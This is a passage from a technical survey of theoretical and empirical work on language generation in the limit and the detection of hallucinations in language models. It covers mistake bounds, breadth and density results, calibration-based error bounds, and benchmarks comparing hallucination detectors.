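Generation is also easier than detection when the collection is small enough for both to be possible. In the earlier example, the two candidates are the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. A generator that outputs only even-length strings is right from the first step. A detector has no such safe policy if the model under test can output every string, because that model hallucinates if the true set is the even-length strings but not if it is all strings. For any proposed bound B on the number of wrong verdicts,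 the adversary can show 2B + 1 different even-length strings, after which the detector has given one of the two verdicts at least B + 1 times. The adversary then completes the enumeration for the candidate that makes that verdict wrong, so the detector exceeds the bound.

For generators, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, proved that log₂ n mistakes, rounded down, are enough for any collection of n infinite languages, provided that the examples do not repeat. With 1,000 candidates, that is nine mistakes. Their generator gives every candidate a weight of 1 and then repeats three steps:

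1. Output the unseen statement for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight.
2. When the next example arrives, discard the candidates that lack it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that does not contain the output.

The example was also unseen when the generator chose its output, so the candidates containing the output had at least as much weight as those containing the example. The second step therefore removes at least as much weight as the third adds, and the total never exceeds n. Each mistake doubles the weight of K, so 2ᴹ is at most n after M mistakes.

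For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues obtained a bound on the number of mistakes that grows with the logarithm of K's position i on the list. Achieving this bound requires allowing the last mistake to come later, because any algorithm that matches Charikar and Pabbaraju's guarantees on when the last mistake occurs must in some cases make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

### Covering all of K

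A generator that draws its statements from only a small part of K may be truthful but not very useful. Researchers use the term "breadth" for how much of K it covers. To study breadth, they let the generator specify a set of statements at each step instead of a single one. Full breadth without hallucination means that, from some step onward, this set contains exactly the true statements that have not yet appeared.

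*On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that, for a large class of generators, generating every true statement not among the examples, and no false ones, is as hard as identifying K, the set of all true statements. The outputs and the examples together make up K, so the generator has in effect classified every statement in the domain correctly. A learner can use this classification to identify K, as an earlier section showed.

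The learner must be able to check whether the generator can output a given statement. No program can do this for every generator, since the question can encode the halting problem. But a program can do it for any model that generates one token at a time, with a finite computation for each, by checking that the model could output each token of the statement in turn. The result therefore covers ordinary language models. Kalavasis and colleagues later removed this restriction and proved that full breadth is possible exactly when the collection meets Angluin's condition. So full breadth, identification and detection from true examples are possible for the same countable collections of infinite languages.

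They also proved that Angluin's condition is necessary to guarantee any property that a generator cannot have for two candidates at once. For example, without the condition, no training method that uses only true examples can guarantee even that the generator's hallucination rate is strictly lower when K is the truth than when any other candidate is.

Training on false statements labelled as false makes full breadth possible again for every countable collection. The generator identifies K by Gold's method of elimination, then outputs members of K that have not yet appeared. If the labelled examples are drawn at random, *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

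As with detection, the labels have to distinguish between the candidates. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a generator that has a perfect proof checker and whose target is the set of mathematically valuable theorems. The checker rejects every invalid statement but accepts both trivial and valuable theorems. If every candidate contains only valid theorems and the checker accepts the same statements whichever one is the target, its answers cannot distinguish between the candidates. Li, Han and colleagues proved that full breadth still requires Angluin's condition in this case.

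A slightly weaker goal is approximate breadth, in which the output set contains no false statements and misses at most finitely many true ones. A generator can achieve this for the all-or-all-but-one collection by outputting, at each step, every statement except the lowest-numbered one not yet seen. If statement 5 is false, the generator eventually always leaves it out. If every statement is true, it leaves out one true statement at each step, and that statement keeps changing. Either way, its output set eventually contains no false statements. The generator never has to decide whether the statement it leaves out is false, but a detector judging a model that outputs every statement does.

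If the output set also has to stop changing, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that approximate breadth again requires Angluin's full condition. Otherwise it requires only their weaker version, which the regular languages still fail. The table shows what is possible from true examples alone:

| Task | Multiples | All-or-all-but-one | Infinite regular languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generate new true statements | yes | yes | yes |
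| Generate with approximate breadth | yes | yes | no |
| Generate with full breadth | yes | no | no |
| Detect hallucination | yes | no | no |

### Covering half of K over time

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, returned to generators that output one statement at a time and asked how much of K they cover over the whole game. Let O be the set of everything the generator ever outputs, and list the members of K in a fixed order as k₁, k₂, k₃, …. The lower density of O in K is

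lim inf (N → ∞) |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N.

A lower density of one half means that, for large N, the generator covers at least about half of the first N true statements.

The output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have density zero. Suppose the list of candidates begins with the set of all numbers, followed by the sets M₁, M₂ and so on, where Mₖ contains the numbers 1 to k and all powers of two. Let K be the set of all numbers, and let the adversary show 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. The last critical candidate is almost always the first Mₖ that contains the examples so far, and its smallest unseen member is the next power of two. The algorithm's outputs are all true, but it outputs only powers of two, and so only nine of the first 1,000 numbers.

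No generator can guarantee more than half of K, even if it knows K. The adversary can always show the first member of K on the list that neither side has produced, so it takes at least half of every initial stretch of the list before the generator does. Kleinberg and Wei first built a generator that guarantees one eighth for every countable collection. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised this to one half, which is optimal.

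The second paper also lets the adversary show only an infinite part of K. If that part has lower density α in K, the best guarantee is α/2. Suppose statement 5 is the only false one and the adversary shows only even-numbered statements. The generator cannot find out which candidate is K, but it can limit itself to statements that several candidates share, leaving out 1, then 1 and 3, then 1, 3 and 5. Once it leaves out 5, every statement it considers is true.

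Another of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithms outputs a candidate language at each step. From some step onward the candidate is always a subset of K, and it equals K at infinitely many steps. This is too weak for identification, but it allows a partial form of detection for every countable collection of infinite languages. At step t, an observer checks whether the members of G among the first t statements all belong to the candidate. If G hallucinates, then from some step onward the observer always reports a hallucination. If G contains only true statements, the observer answers "no hallucination" infinitely often, but it may also raise infinitely many false alarms. No finite part of the sequence of verdicts shows which case holds.

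### Generators that never stop making mistakes

Real models keep hallucinating, so several papers from 2026 allow infinitely many errors but limit how often they occur. For countable collections, a generator can produce true statements without this allowance, but can cover more of K with it.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, considered an adversary that permanently withholds part of K. Their generator mixes safe outputs with occasional exploration. A simple version explores at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time outputting the first statement in the domain that neither side has produced. Only about 20 of the first million outputs are explorations, so the share of errors tends to zero, but the generator still eventually outputs every true statement that the adversary withholds. If the adversary reveals a tenth of K, evenly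 spread, the generator covers at least 90 per cent of K, while a generator that must eventually stop making mistakes can guarantee only 5 per cent. If the adversary reveals all of K, the limit of one half still applies.

This generator also eventually outputs every false statement in the domain, since no false statement appears among the examples. Its error rate tends to zero, but by the standard of Karbasi and colleagues, the set of all its outputs has the worst possible level of hallucination.

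Errors can also help a generator cover K sooner. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), Ganju, McVoy and colleagues count the i-th true statement only if the generator outputs it by a deadline, step D(i). They prove that for some countable collection, the adversary can hold every generator that eventually stops making mistakes to a lower density of zero, whatever the deadlines. With the sets Mₖ above and the set of all numbers, for example, the adversary can enumerate one Mₖ for so long that the generator has to stay almost entirely inside it while the deadlines for most other numbers pass.

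Ganju and colleagues showed that, for every countable collection, a generator can achieve the optimal density of one half with an error rate that tends to zero, provided that the deadline D(i) for the i-th statement grows faster than linearly in i. The error rate must not fall too fast, however. If D(i) = i², a generator whose number of errors in t steps grows more slowly than √t may still achieve only density zero.

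For uncountable collections, whether generation is possible can depend on the permitted error rate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for every rate β above zero and up to one, some uncountable collection allows generation with errors in at most a share β of steps in the long run, but not with any smaller share. This cannot happen with a countable collection, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any such collection.

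Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that for some uncountable collections, such as the collection of all infinite subsets of the domain, an adversary can prevent a generator from ever producing a true statement. The adversary never shows a statement that the generator has already output, and lets K be the set of statements it does show, so every output is false.

Labelled examples don't help the generator here. The adversary can label all the generator's outputs false when they appear in the stream, while labelling infinitely many other statements true. But the detection rule for labelled examples works for any collection, so an observer can detect hallucinations in any fixed model, even though no generator can learn to avoid them.

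## Which assumptions the impossibility depends on

Karbasi and colleagues simplify real language models in several ways, and they argue that these simplifications only strengthen the negative result. The argument holds when a simplification makes the detector's task easier. In their game, the examples contain no errors, the detector has unlimited computing power, and it only has to be right in the limit. A detector that could handle occasional errors in its examples, or that needed less time, would also succeed in the game, so the impossibility result rules it out too.

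The assumption that every statement is clearly true or clearly false is harder to defend. Karbasi and colleagues call their result "a strong indication" that detection is even harder in practice. But a detector that doesn't have to judge unclear statements could have an easier task, if those are the statements on which the possible worlds differ.

The defence fails for features of the game that make detection harder. The adversary chooses the order of the examples, the list of worlds can be infinite, a single false output counts as hallucination, and the detector has access only to what the model can say. Removing any one of these features might make detection possible.

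### Worlds that contradict one another

Detection from true statements alone can fail only if one candidate language (the set of statements true in one possible world) is a proper subset of another. Otherwise, every candidate language has a tell-tale set, so a detector exists.

Ordinary logic rules out such nesting. Suppose the domain contains the negation of every statement, and each world contains either a statement or its negation, but not both. If a world K were a proper subset of a world K′, some statement x would belong to K′ but not to K. Then "not x" would belong to K and therefore to K′, so K′ would contain both x and "not x", which contradicts the assumption.

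This argument is not in the work of Karbasi and colleagues, but it follows from their definitions. A true "not x" shows that x is false, so a detector can treat a stream of true statements as a labelled enumeration. Whenever a true statement arrives, the detector queries G about the other statement in its pair, which must be false, and then follows the earlier rule for false labels. It succeeds for every collection, because the negation of every false statement in G eventually appears.

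True statements can replace explicit negations if every false statement contradicts some true one and the detector can recognise the contradiction. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contradicts every other answer to the question, and a person's true birthday contradicts 364 false ones. Sometimes a single statement is enough for a whole collection. In the all-or-all-but-one collection, where a program has at most one bug, if the domain also contains "the program has a bug" and "the program has no bug", the world without a bug no longer contains any of the other worlds, so a detector exists.

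Real text, however, rarely contains the negation of each error. If a model invents a court case, no newspaper has reported that the case never took place. If a stream contains every true statement that the program works on some input but omits all statements about failures and bugs, it is the same stream as in the original all-or-all-but-one collection, and every detector fails.

The reply is good, but it also makes the theorem less applicable in practice. In the game, every true statement in the domain eventually appears. Applying the impossibility to real text requires assuming that the text covers all the relevant affirmative truths and omits statements that would contradict the model's errors. This assumption is plausible when the model invents court cases, but much less so when it gets capital cities wrong.

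### Finitely many worlds

The impossibility also requires infinitely many candidate worlds, since every finite collection of them is identifiable. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes finite collections as "the most natural family of languages for which identification is possible". If statements have a maximum length, the domain is finite, and so is the number of candidate worlds. A detector then exists, and the remaining question is how much data it needs.

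It may need a great deal. Take N numbered statements, of which either all are true or exactly one is false, and let the model output all of them. Suppose each example is a random draw in which every true statement is equally likely. To tell the world in which everything is true from the one in which only statement i is false, a detector has to rely on whether i appears. If everything is true, the chance that n draws all miss i is

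(1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

Any sequence of draws that misses i is at least as likely in the other world, and the detector must give the same output for it in both. Its error probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to at least this number. To be right 90 per cent of the time in each world, the detector needs about 1.6N examples, or 1.6 million for a million statements. With the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens mentioned earlier, it would need far too many examples to be useful in practice.

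Statistical learning theory studies when a fixed number of examples is enough. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) considered a learner that sees only randomly drawn true statements but has to classify both true and false ones. Its error is the probability that it misjudges a random statement. For any required accuracy, some number of examples must be enough for every target and every distribution. In learning in the limit, by contrast, that number may depend on the target and on the order of the examples.

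If the examples carry labels, such a number exists exactly when the collection has finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of statements that the candidates can divide into true and false in every possible way. If the learner sees only true statements, the VC dimension must stay finite when the collection also includes all finite intersections of its candidates. The learner then outputs the statements that are true in every candidate that fits the examples, so it never calls a false statement true.

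That set may not be in the collection of candidates. Ben-David and colleagues settled the case where the learner has to name a candidate. The collection must then have finite VC dimension and meet a further condition, which they call uniform exterior separability. Under this condition, any set of examples has a short list of candidates that fit it, and each statement the examples don't prove true belongs to only a small share of the list. The length of the list may depend on how small this share has to be, but not on the examples. A learner that picks from the list at random therefore rarely accepts any particular false statement.

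Applied to the collections in the earlier sections, these criteria give a different picture from learning in the limit:

| Collection | In the limit, from true examples | From a fixed number of labelled examples | From a fixed number of true examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any finite collection | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiples | yes | no | no |
| All-or-all-but-one | no | yes | no |

The all-or-all-but-one collection has VC dimension 1, because no candidate makes more than one statement false. But its intersections can omit any finite set of statements, so their VC dimension is infinite. A learner that sees only true examples must still judge the statements it hasn't seen. If the truths are spread evenly over a vast number of statements, it must accept most of the unseen ones to be accurate. But one unseen statement may be false and make up half of the test questions, and the learner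 can't tell which one from the true examples.

The multiples fail for a different reason. Take the numbers 6, 10 and 15. L₁ contains all three, L₂ only 6 and 10, L₆ only 6, and L₇ none of them, and other candidates pick out the remaining four subsets. The same construction works for sets of any finite size, so the VC dimension is infinite. A learner always identifies the right set of multiples eventually, but no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every set.

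For finite collections, the labels affect how much data is needed. The VC dimension of n candidates is at most log₂ n, but the VC dimension of their intersections can be as large as n. This happens, for example, when exactly one of n statements is false and each candidate rules out a different one.

### Generating statements and classifying them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relate a model's error rate to the difficulty of classifying statements as valid or not. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text follows a distribution p that gives errors zero probability, and the trained model outputs statements according to a distribution p̂. Its error rate, err, is the probability that it outputs a member of E.

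The classification task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", starts with a coin flip. Heads produces a valid statement drawn from p, and tails produces an error drawn uniformly from E. The classifier has to say which it is. Any language model can serve as a classifier by accepting a statement x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the probability that this classifier is wrong, then

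err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Let A be the set of accepted statements, and let δ be the difference between the probability of A under the model and its probability under the training text. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues show that standard pre-training pushes it towards zero.

The proof is short. Because each side of the coin has probability one half, 2 · err_iiv is the sum of two quantities, and each has a simple bound:

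- One quantity is the share of E that the classifier accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so this share is at most the probability that the model outputs an accepted error.
- The other is the probability, under p, of a valid statement that the classifier rejects. This is at most δ plus the probability that the model outputs a rejected statement. Rejected valid statements contribute at most 1/|E| each to that probability, so at most |V|/|E| in total, and rejected errors make up the rest.

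Adding the bounds gives err + |V|/|E| + δ, which proves the inequality.

Suppose the model has to state a person's birthday that never appears in the training text, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the valid one, so 2 · err_iiv is 1. With δ equal to zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the true rate is 364/365.

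Kalai and colleagues also show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. A base model is one that has only been through pre-training. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from that share, where N is the number of training examples, along with two smaller terms. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate in this example is about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

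For calibrated models, generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying them, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generators succeed where no detector can. The two results are compatible because a calibrated model must distribute its outputs roughly as the training text does, while their generator can limit its outputs to a small, safe part of K. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates, so it must be badly calibrated. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

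Read in the other direction, the inequality gives a limited positive result for detection. If a model is well calibrated and rarely wrong, and possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements, the model's own probabilities separate most valid statements from random errors. The inequality guarantees little for a model that is often wrong, and it does not help an observer without labels determine whether a model is rarely or often wrong.

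### Random examples instead of an adversary

Karbasi and colleagues state without proof that their results extend to randomly generated data. In the usual version of this setting, which Angluin studied in 1988, the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every member of K a positive probability and everything else zero. The detector doesn't know the distribution.

Their claim also holds when the examples are random. With probability 1, every true statement eventually appears, so a detector that succeeds against the adversary also succeeds on random data. The method for turning a detector into a learner also works on a random stream, so if a detector succeeds there, the collection must be identifiable from random examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that when Angluin's condition holds, a learner's probability of error can fall almost exponentially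 with the number of examples, and that when it fails, no learner achieves any rate. Charikar and colleagues proved a similar division for learners that may name several candidates at once.

Randomness doesn't help because a distribution can imitate an adversary. An adversary withholds a true statement for a long time, and a distribution can make it extremely rare. For the all-or-all-but-one collection, with a model that outputs every statement, one can build a bad distribution for any given detector as follows:

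1. Start with a distribution that gives one statement probability zero and every other statement a positive probability. The first statement is then false, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. Find a step at which it does so with probability at least 90 per cent.
2. Give the missing statement a probability so small that it will almost certainly not appear before that step. Take away all the probability of another statement, further down the list, that was also almost certain not to appear by then. Find a later step at which the detector again reports a hallucination with probability at least 90 per cent.
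3. Continue in this way forever, making each change so small that it hardly affects the draws up to the steps already found.

Every statement has positive probability in the resulting distribution, so every statement is true. But at each of infinitely many steps, the detector has at least, say, an 80 per cent chance of reporting a hallucination. It therefore has at least an 80 per cent chance of raising infinitely many false alarms.

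This construction works only if the detector doesn't know the distribution. If the detector knows how often each true statement should appear, it can treat a statement's long absence from the sample as evidence that the statement is false. Suppose statement 10 would have probability 1/1,024 if it were true. The chance of it then being missing from 14,200 draws would be less than one in a million. At step m, the detector can limit how many statements it judges so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below 1/m². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 it raises only finitely many false alarms. A false statement in G never appears in the sample, so from some step on, the detector always reports it.

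Researchers found such ways around Gold's negative result early on. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, proved that a learner can identify stochastic context-free grammars, which assign a probability to each sentence, although the context-free languages are not identifiable in Gold's game. Alexander Clark's thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, gives a proof of identifiability for collections in which each language comes with a known distribution. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with the examples on an initial part of the domain, so it passes over any candidate containing a string from this part that is missing from the examples. This part grows slowly enough that such missing strings soon become reliable evidence against a candidate.

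*Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) describes a learner that needs only a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. A variant works if the probabilities always decrease along a known ordering of the strings. If a string has then appeared a hundred times, a string earlier in that ordering that has never appeared is almost certainly not in the language.

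Angluin showed in 1988 that a learner can also succeed if the true distribution is somewhere on a list of distributions that a program can compute. A learner without computational limits can succeed whenever a program can compute the true distribution, because there are only countably many programs and so all the distributions they compute fit on one list. At each step, the learner picks the first distribution on the list whose probabilities match the observed frequencies to within a slowly shrinking margin. With probability 1 it settles on the right distribution, and the statements with positive probability under that distribution are exactly K. Such a learner yields a detector for every countable collection.

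Karbasi and colleagues give the detector unlimited computing power to strengthen their negative result. For random data, the impossibility then holds only if the text may follow a distribution that no program can compute. If the detector has to be a program, detection is impossible even for computable distributions. No program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else, and the three-step construction above produces a computable distribution on which the detector fails.

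In practice, how strongly a fact's absence from the training text suggests that it is false depends on the kind of fact. If a large country had moved its capital, the text would almost certainly mention it. Many other facts are mentioned so rarely that their absence means little. The share of facts that appear exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues use in their bound, is also a standard estimate of the probability that the next fact will be one the text has not mentioned. If that share is 20 per cent, a rule that treats everything unmentioned as false will reject about a fifth of the true facts it checks next.

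### Detecting only frequent hallucination

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala observed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which gives every string a positive probability, as many do, must sometimes hallucinate, so the important quantity is the rate. Karbasi and colleagues ask whether detection becomes easier if the detector only has to report that the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold c.

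For some collections, detection is possible if the detector only has to decide whether the density of false statements in G is above or below a threshold. In the all-or-all-but-one collection, at most one statement is false, so the density is zero for any infinite G and a detector can always answer "below the threshold".

For others it doesn't, as with the arithmetic progressions in an earlier section. A similar example uses the positive whole numbers in their usual order. Either all the numbers are true, or the true ones are all the odd numbers plus the even numbers up to some limit m, which may be zero. Let G be the set of all numbers and let c be one quarter. Half of G is false if there is a limit, and none of it is false otherwise.

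The adversary uses the same strategy as for the progressions. It shows the odd numbers in order and adds the next even number each time the detector reports frequent hallucination. The detector must keep reporting this, because all the even numbers not yet shown might be false. In the end every number appears, so all these reports were wrong.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the multiples of 100 replace the odd numbers, and all numbers up to m are also true, then either 99 per cent of G is false or none of it is. The same strategy defeats every detector. For any threshold below one, there is a collection of this kind.

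The density may not be a single number. Kleinberg and Wei note that the upper density of a set, the highest level its share keeps returning to, can be close to one while the lower density is close to zero. For instance, if the false numbers are those with an even number of digits, they make up about 91 per cent of the numbers up to 9,999 but about 9 per cent of those up to 99,999. A threshold of one half would then have no clear meaning unless one also specified which density to use.

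A threshold is far more useful when labels are available. If people correctly label 738 random outputs of a model, the share labelled false is within five percentage points of the model's true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. This follows from a standard bound on random samples and holds regardless of how many statements the model can make.

### Looking inside the model

Even a complete description of G wouldn't help the detector, as an earlier section showed. Access to the model's internal states might help, because two models with the same outputs can have different internal states, and the difference could carry information about K.

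Whether a model's internal states help a detector depends on how the model was trained. Suppose developers train a model on the true statements 1 to m from the all-or-all-but-one collection, and the model generalises so that it can output every numbered statement. Its internal states then depend only on those m examples, the training method and chance, so they would be the same whether every statement is true or one later statement is false. Even a detector with access to all the internal states and the full training history would fail, because the adversary could withhold statements above m one at a time.

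For this collection, a model's internal states can't make up for missing information if developers trained the model only on true statements that the detector also receives. They can help if the training included something else, such as statements labelled as false, the results of experiments, or text that refutes common errors. For example, if developers trained the model on a failed test of input 700, its internal states may still reflect that failure, even if the model later generates the claim that the program works on every input.

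Internal states can also show that a model is guessing. In the birthday example, the model spreads its probability over 365 dates. A detector that sees these probabilities can flag whichever date the model outputs, without knowing the right date. This works less well if the probabilities are unreliable. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they argue that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated.

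Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, likewise holds that no internal signal can certify truth in the worst case, though such signals can predict errors on average. Karpowicz suggests checking instead whether a given body of evidence implies the answer. A program can do this under certain conditions, because the check requires only the answer and the evidence. But the check can accept a false answer if the evidence is wrong, and it can reject a true answer that the evidence doesn't support.

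### Prompts

Karbasi and colleagues leave out prompts. They expect their results to extend to models that respond to prompts, but they don't prove it. The negative result extends easily if a prompt and its response are treated as a single statement, as Kalai and colleagues do in their bound. K then contains every pair in which the response is correct, and G every pair that the model can produce. The original game is the special case in which the only prompt is empty, so a detector that worked for every collection with prompts would also work for every collection without them, which the negative result rules out.

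Prompts can still make detection possible if they make different responses contradict each other. Suppose each prompt is a question with exactly one correct response, and the domain contains only one phrasing of that response. A true pair then rules out every other response to the same question, so no world is a proper subset of another. If every question eventually appears with its answer, a detector can succeed from true examples alone. With yes-or-no questions, the stream is equivalent to a labelled enumeration, because "Does the program work on input 700?" has to appear with either "yes" or "no".

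Questions with several correct responses don't have this effect. For the prompt "Name an input on which the program works", the correct responses are either all inputs or all but one. This recreates the all-or-all-but-one collection within a single prompt, and no number of correct responses can show that an input not yet named is an incorrect response.

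## Whether the results support training on human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues present their theorems as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model trained on raw text into a helpful assistant. They also call expert feedback, especially false statements labelled as such, "fundamentally necessary" for automated hallucination detection.

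RLHF has two steps, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers first train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r(x, y). They usually assume that a person prefers y₁ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

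Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer whose score is 2 higher wins 88 per cent of the time. In the second step, developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

To get from the theorems to RLHF, one needs four premises:

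1. Pre-training shows a model, and any detector built from the same text, only true statements.
2. True statements are not enough for detection, so a detector needs labelled false ones.
3. The labels have to come from human experts.
4. RLHF supplies such labels, and this is why it makes models more reliable.

Karbasi and colleagues don't present the argument in this form, and the experiments they cite mostly concern detectors, not RLHF. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were poor at spotting errors in other models' answers. In 2023, Niu and colleagues improved detection by training on answers in which people had marked the hallucinations, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier also learned from labelled sentences. These experiments show that labels help a detector, but that isn't enough to support the argument.

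### Errors and corrections in pre-training text

In the detection game, every example is true, but real training text contains many mistakes. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Karbasi and colleagues reply that clean examples only make the detector's task easier, as explained in the previous section. This is a good reply for unmarked errors.

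Such errors also make some hallucinations harder to detect in practice. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* that a model may repeat a mistake from its training text with little uncertainty, so a detector that looks for uncertainty misses it.

The reply doesn't work for corrections. A correction labels a claim as false, and ordinary text contains many corrections, in fact-checks, retractions and lists of common myths. Some of them concern the errors of language models. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has counted 2,203 legal cases involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. When a judge writes in an order that a precedent cited by a model doesn't exist, the judge labels the model's actual output as false, and later models may train on that order.

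These labels cover only the invented cases that reached a court and were noticed. Most invented cases are never publicly corrected, so the theorem about true statements still describes a large part of the problem. But public corrections show that a model's training data can contain labelled falsehoods before any rater sees its answers. They support the claim that such labels are useful, and weaken the claim that the labels must come from a separate feedback stage.

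### Whether a detector needs labels

One theorem shows that true statements alone fail for most collections, and the other shows that complete labels always suffice. Together they don't establish that labels are necessary, because other information might also suffice. Earlier sections gave examples, such as true statements that contradict the false ones, or knowledge of how often each fact should appear in the text.

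The best reply is to weaken the premise slightly. The theorems imply that if a collection isn't identifiable, a detector needs something beyond an arbitrary stream of true statements, and that labels are the only supplement that works for every collection without further assumptions.

Whether practical detectors need labels is an empirical question. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four open-weight models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The table shows averages over eight question-answering datasets for six of the detectors:

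| Detector | Training signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAPLMA | labelled answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | labelled answers | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| MIND | automatic labels from Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Self-evaluation | none | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
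| Perplexity | none | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT | none | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, reads a model's internal states, as do PRISM and MIND. Self-evaluation prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true, perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and the version of SelfCheckGPT shown here checks several answers to the same question for contradictions.

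Labels help modestly. The best detector without training is five points behind SAPLMA on average and level with it on Qwen3 14B. MIND does as well as SAPLMA without a human annotator, but it still uses labels, which an automatic procedure based on Wikipedia produces.

The results for the three untrained methods don't contradict the impossibility theorem. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks typical answers, and a detector that scores 0.7 still makes many mistakes. The theorem concerns a detector that must give a verdict on everything a model can say, against an adversary, and make no errors after some step.

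A more serious worry about the untrained methods is which errors they find. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, retested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on factual questions, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They put each question to the model in up to 30 paraphrases and with different instructions. This let them separate three kinds of wrong response:

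- errors that some rephrasing corrects;
- confident errors that persist however one asks;
- responses in which the model admits that it is unsure.

The seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest risk scores to responses of the last kind, where the user already has a warning. When the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent of all wrong responses. But the detectors missed an average of half of those that remained, up from about a third, and this rate varied widely between detectors.

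This is probably the best empirical support for the second premise. A model that is confidently wrong shows few outward signs of it, so a detector needs other evidence that the answer is false. The model's internal states can provide some, though. Kim and colleagues found that signals from these states caught persistent errors better than the model's stated confidence did.

### How many labels, and how far they carry

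In the detection game, no number of examples labeled false is enough if it is fixed in advance, but researchers can measure how many labels a practical detector needs to do well on answers like those in its training set.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how well DeBERTa, a small language model that reads an answer's text and classifies it, detected hallucinations after training on different numbers of labelled examples. The labels came from HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. With 2,100 examples, F1 was 0.01, so the detector had learned nothing useful. With 5,300, F1 was 0.70, which was most of the improvement gained from the full set of 21,000.

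Far fewer labels can be enough if the detector starts from better signals. Wang, Jin and colleagues, in *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), built a detector for models that describe images. It measures how each part of the model divides its attention between the image, the prompt and the text written so far. With a few hundred labelled words of each kind, faithful and hallucinated, the detector achieved most of the performance it had with the full training set. Lee, Seo and Lim, in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), reached an AUROC of 0.952 with plain logistic regression on the internal states of models with about seven billion parameters. Almost all of the signal lay along a single direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. They claim this only for their controlled setting of paired examples.

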